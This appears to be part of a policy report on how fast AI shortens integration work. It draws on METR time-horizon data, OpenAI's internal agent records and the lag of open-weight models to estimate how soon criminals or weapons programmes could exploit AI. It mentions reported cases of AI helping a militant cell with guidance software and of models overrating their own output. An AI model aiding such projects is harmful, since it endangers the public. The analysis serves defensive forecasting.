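In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of about five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%.

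METR proposed unwritten knowledge of the code as one explanation for why AI did not help programmers in its trial. The programmers knew why each project did things in its own way, but the models lacked this information, so much of their output had to be corrected or thrown away. The projects were also very large, the models were unreliable, and people kept using AI because they wrongly thought it was helping. The trial could not separate these causes.

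That result is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. If unwritten knowledge caused the original slowdown, better models and tools seem to have removed most of its effect in less than a year, at least for software, where the code records much of what the experts know.

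Skilled people in the first trial also misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. This is a reason to distrust the time savings that workers report in surveys by McKinsey, Gallup and Lazer's team, which depend on the same kind of judgement.

Records of actual output are more reliable than survey answers. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, used such records to study 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained most, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations,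 so it could pass on to beginners habits that the best workers had never written down.

This result fits the tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues, though the study took place in a real company over months. It also relied on the company's enormous archive of its own experts at work. A bank or an air force might have such an archive for some jobs, but a new criminal group would have to steal one or work without it.

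### Engineers who come with the software

AI companies increasingly send "forward-deployed engineers" to work inside a customer's business, a practice Palantir made well known. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that monthly job advertisements for these engineers had risen by more than 800% between January and September. OpenAI expected to have about fifty, and Anthropic planned a fivefold expansion of the team that includes its own. According to The Information, OpenAI charged at least $10 million for customising its models in this way. Israel's defence ministry agreed to pay about as much for help from Microsoft's engineers.

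A supplier would not hire such expensive engineers if customers could integrate the model using only a manual. But the growth figure starts from a very small number, and fifty engineers can visit only a tiny fraction of a large supplier's customers. The rest have to learn to do the integration themselves, hire a consultant, or wait for a product that takes less skill to integrate.

The engineers help to create that product. When they solve the same problem for several customers, their employer can build the solution into its software and sell it to the next customer without sending engineers. Their numbers are therefore evidence that integration expertise is scarce today, but their work reduces that scarcity over time. McKinsey's Lieven Van der Veken says that many business leaders used to assume AI was too difficult for their own technical staff and now ask what they need to build tools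 themselves.

As long as customers depend on visiting engineers, the supplier knows who its customers are and what they are building, so it is much better able to refuse a dangerous one than a company that sells anonymous subscriptions.

### How far the comparison holds

Business surveys overstate how long a criminal gang would need to adopt AI, partly because criminals can tolerate errors that would seriously damage a company. A chatbot that insults one customer in a hundred would cause a scandal at a bank, but a romance scammer with the same error rate would lose only one victim in a hundred. Criminals also skip the privacy reviews and legal checks that delay companies.

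But unlike a company, a gang cannot sign a $10 million contract with OpenAI, and it may lose its accounts at any moment. It also cannot trust new recruits, so hiring the specialist it needs is risky. These handicaps matter little for a fraud that one person can run from a chat window, but much more for an operation that has to connect many people and systems over several months.

Among business users of AI, the best comparison for a lone fraudster is probably an employee with a personal ChatGPT account, who gets some benefit on the first day and never integrates anything. We can learn almost nothing about such employees from figures on failed company projects.

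Armed forces are more like the largest companies. They have money, old computer systems and many rules, and their mistakes can kill people. Unlike companies, they do not have to make a profit, and in peacetime no competitor drives them out of business for being slow. Their staff seem to take up AI much as other employees do. Most people with Maven accounts at US Central Command were not regular users in 2024, and among American employees today, 49% say their organisation has introduced AI while 32% use it at least a few times a week. Procurement rules add to the delay, so an army that tries to connect AI to everything it owns will probably take longer than a big company does. Giving a small unit cheap drones and letting it experiment is a task closer in size to that of the mid-sized firms.

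Averages can mislead about both military and criminal use. Even if most companies gained nothing from AI, it would still matter a great deal if the 6% with large gains included a weapons manufacturer, or if one gang learned what the most productive 9% of workers already know.

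## Measurements of how fast AI takes over integration work

In most companies, people still do the integration work, which takes them months or years. That will change if models learn to do it themselves. Nobody measures this shift directly, partly because integration is different in every organisation. The closest substitutes are tests of the length of tasks AI can finish alone, mostly in software, and records of what AI agents do inside the companies that build them.

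### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of experienced programmers, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results and found the task length at which it crosses 50%. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, and a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

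The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

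A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours, so the horizon must double about 2.6 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take nine to ten months, until around September 2027. In METR's earlier data, for 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled only about every seven months (METR, 2026). If progress slowed to that pace, the horizon would reach a working month in about eighteen months, in mid-2028.

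### How firm the numbers are

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Skilled people who will spend several days on a test are hard to find, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By early 2026, the whole set was also nearly too easy to measure the strongest models, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives as the reason for designing longer tasks.

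The margins of error become very wide when there are few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided in March that this was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed, but the January guess seems to have been better than the March revision.

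In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler redid METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, which would move the one-month mark a little over four months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

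Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that AI had hardly more trouble with a 30-minute task than with a 2-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This barely affects the forecast for 2027, because the best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. But the data contain few tasks longer than a day, so nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again or rises more steeply beyond that length.

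### What success on half of checkable tasks leaves out

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on the consequences of a failure and whether anyone notices it. Someone who can recognise a failure can run the model again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. They often aren't, however, because a model that finishes half of all tasks may finish some of them every time and others never. If errors go unnoticed, a project with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, would come out right about once in a thousand tries.

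METR's longest horizons also come from tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a computer can verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

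METR has begun testing models on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models have improved on hard-to-score tasks too, so the lag may not be permanent.

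Passing an automatic check is not always enough, even in programming. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. They also want code that fits the rest of the program and that other people can maintain.

Integration tasks vary in how easily their results can be checked. Connecting a scheduling program to a hospital's records is easy to check, because the data either arrive or they do not. It is much harder to check whether someone has learned which unwritten rules the surgeons will insist on. METR's earlier tasks also gave the model everything it needed at the start, whereas for the hospital schedulers in Yinchuan, finding out what information the program needed was a large part of the job.

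### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Company records are a useful check on the benchmarks because they cover work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed the jobs that its researchers gave them. For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March.

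That average combines very different success rates for different kinds of job. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Writing serving code is arguably closer to integration, since the code has to work with particular hardware and with everything else the company runs. An organisation that needed both kinds of work would still have to employ people who could write the serving code.

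The 46% figure implies that OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of two to three hours on the company's own work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison using a stricter standard of 80% success. He calculates that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, and that the gap is growing.

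Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, but the multiples are less reliable than the direction. The multiples depend on converting one benchmark index into METR's hours, and the 80% standard is very sensitive to impossible jobs. If a fifth of the jobs that researchers handed over were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam acknowledges this problem, and also that Anthropic's models, which the comparison mostly leaves out, may be further ahead.

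OpenAI published earlier figures in September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The company expects the jobs that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

The September report also has some of the best available evidence that AI can replace local know-how. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. People used to pass on this kind of relational tacit knowledge in person, much as the laser builders did, and agents now seem to supply a good part of it.

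OpenAI is close to an ideal setting for AI to do integration work. Its agents can read the company's code and see failed experiments, and the person asking is an expert who can usually tell whether the answer worked. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, four times the level of mid-August. A customer paying list prices for that much AI would spend about $50,000 in a working month, enough to hire several programmers in many countries. A small group could use far less AI and still benefit, but it would not get the results that OpenAI reports.

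### A test against staff standards

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against what they would expect from a colleague, and no model fully met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

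The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This matters a good deal for integration, because a model that overrates its own work is a poor substitute for the person who decides whether a system is ready.

But two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and the test set a higher standard than most of the actors who worry governments need to meet. A fraudster or a small militia may accept work that a research institute would send back, and work at 82% of a good employee's standard, available at any hour, is a big help to someone who could not have hired that employee. The test is better evidence about organisations whose mistakes have serious consequences. It also covers research and analysis at one small organisation, which is different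 from connecting software to a radar or a payment system.

### The second clock: when anyone can run the model

All these figures describe the best models, which companies can monitor and withdraw. A second measure is how long an open-weight model takes to match them. Once one does, no supplier can switch it off, and safeguards do little to stop anyone who can modify it.

*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) compared open-weight models with state-of-the-art models on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A January 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate the models of late 2026, so the lag may have changed.

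If the lag is still between three and seven months and horizons double every 3.6 months, open-weight models are about one or two doublings behind. When the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours, the best open-weight model would have a horizon of roughly 7 to 15 hours. The actual horizon may be lower, because developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Open-weight models were also somewhat behind in the Frontier Red Team's weapons tests.

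Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, which was one of the complaints on the criminal forums. The hardware requirement delays people only briefly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) for the time between when the first few developers reach a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Toner argues that keeping the capability in a few hands indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce each year. She says governments and companies should instead expect it to spread and use the buffer to prepare, for example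 by repairing vulnerable software.

The length of the buffer depends partly on falling training costs, which Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analysed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Training a model of a given ability costs less each year because computer chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. As a result, more people can afford to train a model of that ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

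If the cost of training a model of a given capability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years, and many more organisations could train one. A developer that still spent $100 million could then put eight times as much effective computing power into its next model. The leaders can therefore stay ahead while others reach their earlier level. Open-weight models spread access faster, because one organisation pays for the training and everyone else pays only to run the model.

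The leaders' advantage helps most where the two sides compete directly. A bank with the newest model may find and fix its weaknesses before a gang with last year's model can exploit them. The advantage helps much less against an attacker who only needs something adequate. Kemp's basic centrifuges had not improved since the 1960s but were still good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb.

### How much of a project can AI shorten?

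Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 40 are software integration, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The 40 weeks become 4, the other 60 don't change, and the project takes 64 weeks. If 80 of the 100 weeks are software integration, those become 8, and the project takes 28. By Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its original time.

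| Weeks of software in a 100-week project | AI makes software 10 times faster | AI does the software instantly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 64 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 80 | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 95 | 14.5 weeks | 5 weeks |

Once AI has sped up the software work tenfold, even an infinitely fast model would save only four more weeks in the first project. In the last project, it would cut the remaining time by almost two-thirds. A steep trend in time horizons can therefore matter far more for some kinds of project than for others.

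Digital crime is more like the projects at the bottom of the table. The attacker writes, tests and uses the tools on computers, learns within seconds whether most steps worked, and can usually try again with little loss, so a 50% success rate is quite tolerable. The finished tool can also be copied freely, so one capable person can save thousands of others the work. The remaining work is mostly dealing with people and money. That work still limited cybercrime in the forum studies, and people still handled it in the cases that Anthropic published.

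A weapons developer has to obtain materials, make parts and test them, and a failed test can destroy something that took months to build. Claude helped the cell in Yemen with its guidance software, but the cell still needed a rocket to test the software on. In biology, a model could suggest better things to try, but the staff of a factory like the one at Stepnogorsk would still have to make each attempt and wait for the result.

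Cheap drones are closer to digital crime than ballistic missiles, which are at the far extreme. When a drone costs a few hundred dollars and its parts are sold openly, software accounts for more of the remaining work, and a unit can lose ten drones in tests at little cost. Ukraine's $300 guidance modules are an example of how quickly such software can spread once somebody has built it.

The buffer is the open-weight lag of three to seven months plus the time a group needs to finish its project. If the group starts work as soon as it can download a good enough model, a 28-week project gives a buffer of nine to thirteen months from the day the first developer reached that capability, and a 64-week project gives about eighteen to twenty-two months. The buffer is shorter for a group that can use a closed model without being caught, because it does not have to wait for the open-weight one.

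The example leaves out several factors that could matter as much as the speed of the model. If a team writes its software while it waits for parts, faster programming may not bring the finish date forward. If a fault in AI-written software ruins one extra test that takes twelve weeks to repeat, the first project loses a third of the 36 weeks it saved. AI could also shorten the other stages indirectly. Better simulations may reduce the number of physical tests a team needs, and automated laboratories may eventually do some of the work that now requires manual skill.

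Nobody appears to have published a stage-by-stage breakdown of a real weapons programme or criminal operation, so the shares of 40 and 80 weeks are illustrative. Estimating the real shares would probably improve forecasts more than measuring the doubling time more precisely. The slow stages can also change, and some depend on rules that people can revise, such as the Pentagon's security approvals for new AI models.
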